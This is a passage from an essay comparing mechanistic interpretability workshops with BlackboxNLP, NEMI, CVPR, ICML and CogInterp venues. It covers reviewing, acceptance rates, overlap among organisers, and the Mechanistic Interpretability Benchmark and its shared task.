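Light reviewing and non-archival papers are normal for workshops, so a fair test is to compare these two with a similar one. BlackboxNLP is the obvious choice because it covers much the same subject and belongs to the community that made the complaints. Like these two, it is held alongside a large conference, in its case one on NLP.

*The 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025), held in Suzhou, China, on 9 November, received 99 submissions and accepted 57 (58 per cent), comprising 28 full papers, 26 non-archival abstracts and three papers from a competition. The Vienna workshop accepted 65 per cent. The difference is small, and the two rates are not quite comparable because a two-page abstract is easier to write than an eight-page paper.

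The reviewers' workload was no lighter. The organisers name 53 reviewers, so if every submission had two reviews, each reviewer would have read nearly four submissions on average, more than the maximum of three that NeurIPS wanted for its workshops that year.

BlackboxNLP differs mainly in publishing its full papers. Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues (2025) edited them as a volume, *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop*, with an ISBN and a permanent identifier, so readers can cite a fixed version that reviewers approved. Formal publication also gives authors a reason to check everything before the final deadline.

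But formal proceedings can also drive away strong papers, because a team that publishes a result at BlackboxNLP can no longer send it to NeurIPS. The team can instead submit a two-page abstract there, without blind review. In Vienna, the same team could submit eight pages for double-blind review and still try NeurIPS, as four of the nine did. The mechanistic workshop therefore had the stricter review procedure for papers headed to a main track.

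The comparison does not support the charge that reviewing at the Vienna workshop was unusually weak. It is less useful for judging whether reviewers recognised old ideas. BlackboxNLP's reviewers are more likely to know the NLP research of the 2010s, so they would probably have caught more reinvented ideas. Testing this would require sampling papers from each workshop and searching the earlier literature for the same results, which nobody seems to have done.

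The choice between the two venues also depended on the subject. BlackboxNLP is a workshop on language processing, and two of the nine Vienna papers were outside that field, covering an image network and models of board games. But the organisers in Suzhou did not apply this limit strictly, and accepted abstracts about text-to-image models and transformers trained on games of chance.

### Four more meetings

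Other interpretability workshops multiplied during the same period, and the overlap between the people involved in them and those in Vienna and San Diego helps to show whether the organisers had formed a separate group.

The meeting most closely related to the workshops is the New England Mechanistic Interpretability series (NEMI), a one-day meeting not attached to any conference. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the series to David Bau, Max Tegmark and four others, and cite it, along with Vienna, as a mechanistic meeting whose speakers often include established NLP interpretability researchers. Tegmark also helped organise the Vienna workshop, where Bau gave the opening talk. The schedule for NEMI (2024) lists a welcome by Tegmark and an opening keynote by Martin Wattenberg, who later helped organise the San Diego workshop. At NEMI (2025), held at Northeastern University in Boston on 22 August,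 Andrew Lee, another San Diego organiser, presented a poster on the geometry of word vectors.

Computer vision researchers held their own workshop at CVPR in June 2025, and none of its eight organisers, listed in Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues' *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, sat on the other committees. They had asked for donations on Manifund, a fundraising site for charitable projects. Manifund's *the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision* presents the subject as relevant to computer vision well beyond the people who attend CVPR. Unlike the ICML and NeurIPS editions, the workshop had formal proceedings. CVPR's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025) includes a six-page paper on generating medical images. Mechanistic interpretability began with the study of an image network, so the workshop returned to the field's original subject with a new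 group of organisers.

ICML had no mechanistic interpretability workshop in 2025, but it did have one on actionable interpretability, meaning research whose results people can put to use. Its programme had by far the most people in common with the San Diego workshop. Been Kim and Sarah Schwettmann gave invited talks there five months before their keynotes in San Diego, and Barez and Saphra were on its panel. According to the ICML programme, six more of the twelve people NeurIPS lists as San Diego organisers co-authored posters: Nanda and Geiger (three each), Soligo, Heimersheim, Wattenberg and Wiegreffe. In all, seven of the twelve organisers were involved.

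The remaining workshop, CogInterp, was held on the same day as the San Diego workshop. Its organisers wanted to close a different gap, between cognitive scientists and AI researchers, which they blamed partly on "the separation between the fields and communities". CogInterp's *Workshop Schedule* begins with talks by Chris Potts, Stephanie Chan, Ari Holtzman and Erin Grant. None of them gave a talk in Vienna or a keynote in San Diego, though speaking at both workshops on the same day would have been awkward. The two groups still knew each other's work, since two CogInterp organisers had co-written one of Geiger's ICML posters.

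| Meeting | People in common with Vienna or San Diego |
|---|---|
| BlackboxNLP 2025 | No organisers or invited speakers; Mueller, an organiser, won an honourable mention in Vienna |
| NEMI 2024 and 2025 | Tegmark, Bau, Wattenberg and Lee |
| Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision, CVPR 2025 | No organisers |
| Actionable Interpretability, ICML 2025 | Both of its first two invited speakers, and seven of San Diego's twelve organisers |
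| CogInterp, NeurIPS 2025 | No organisers and none of its first four speakers |

The same names appear at several events, which could mean that the mechanistic workshops were open to a wide range of interpretability researchers, or that a few dozen well-connected people were meeting each other in different cities under different titles. A student who knew the field only through NEMI and the ICML and NeurIPS workshops would have heard many of the same people each time.

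The shared names in the table are concentrated in meetings at machine learning conferences and at NEMI. There was much less overlap with BlackboxNLP in 2025, as one would expect from Saphra and Wiegreffe's account of where mechanistic researchers preferred to go.

Authors seem to have moved between the two communities more freely than organisers did. At least one paper, on checking whether a language model's chains of reasoning are sound, was presented at the ICML workshop on actionable interpretability and, four months later, at BlackboxNLP. Seven of BlackboxNLP's 28 full papers mention sparse autoencoders, circuits, steering or neurons in their titles. Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, who co-wrote a software library for finding circuits, work at Anthropic, which usually publishes its interpretability research on its own website. BlackboxNLP's organisers gave the library one of the three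 oral presentations. They also accepted papers on Chinese grammar and ambiguous plurals, the kind of linguistic work that Saphra and Wiegreffe say is still rare among mechanistic researchers.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a long research agenda, also shows company, university and independent researchers working together. Its authors include Geva, Geiger, Tegmark and Wattenberg, who each helped organise at least one of the workshops, as well as researchers from start-ups and AI safety organisations. It appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which reviews papers openly on OpenReview. Researchers who usually published on blogs first had therefore begun to publish through formal peer review, but in a machine learning journal.

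### A benchmark with authors from both sides

The clearest case of cooperation between the mechanistic and NLP communities is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a fixed set of tasks on which researchers can compare methods. Its 23 presenters at ICML's actionable interpretability workshop included Belinkov, Dana Arad and Aaron Mueller, three of BlackboxNLP's seven organisers that year. They also included Geiger and Wiegreffe from the San Diego committee, and Arcuschin, who became an organiser of the mechanistic workshop in 2026.

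MIB measures how well a method finds the circuit that carries out a task, and how well it finds where a model stores a particular intermediate value, such as the carried digit in a sum. The Vienna organisers had asked in 2024 which measures researchers should use to check their interpretations, and Shi and colleagues had shown how much a circuit's score could depend on the test. With a shared benchmark, teams that claim to have found better circuits at least have to test them on the same tasks.

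BlackboxNLP then turned MIB into a competition, which the organisers describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). In a shared task, teams try to solve the same problem and then publish their methods, a format that has been common in NLP for decades. Here the problem came from mechanistic interpretability, and the NLP community supplied the format, the reviewing and the formal publication.

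Few teams took part in the competition. Three published papers on their methods, all for finding circuits, and one of those teams included both Arad and Belinkov. The competition therefore shows that leading figures in the two communities could agree on what to measure, but not that many others had followed them. It is also unclear how much the workshops contributed to this agreement. Mueller had presented a paper in Vienna, and Geiger and Wiegreffe were on the committee for San Diego, but the benchmark came out before the San Diego meeting and its creators could easily have met elsewhere.
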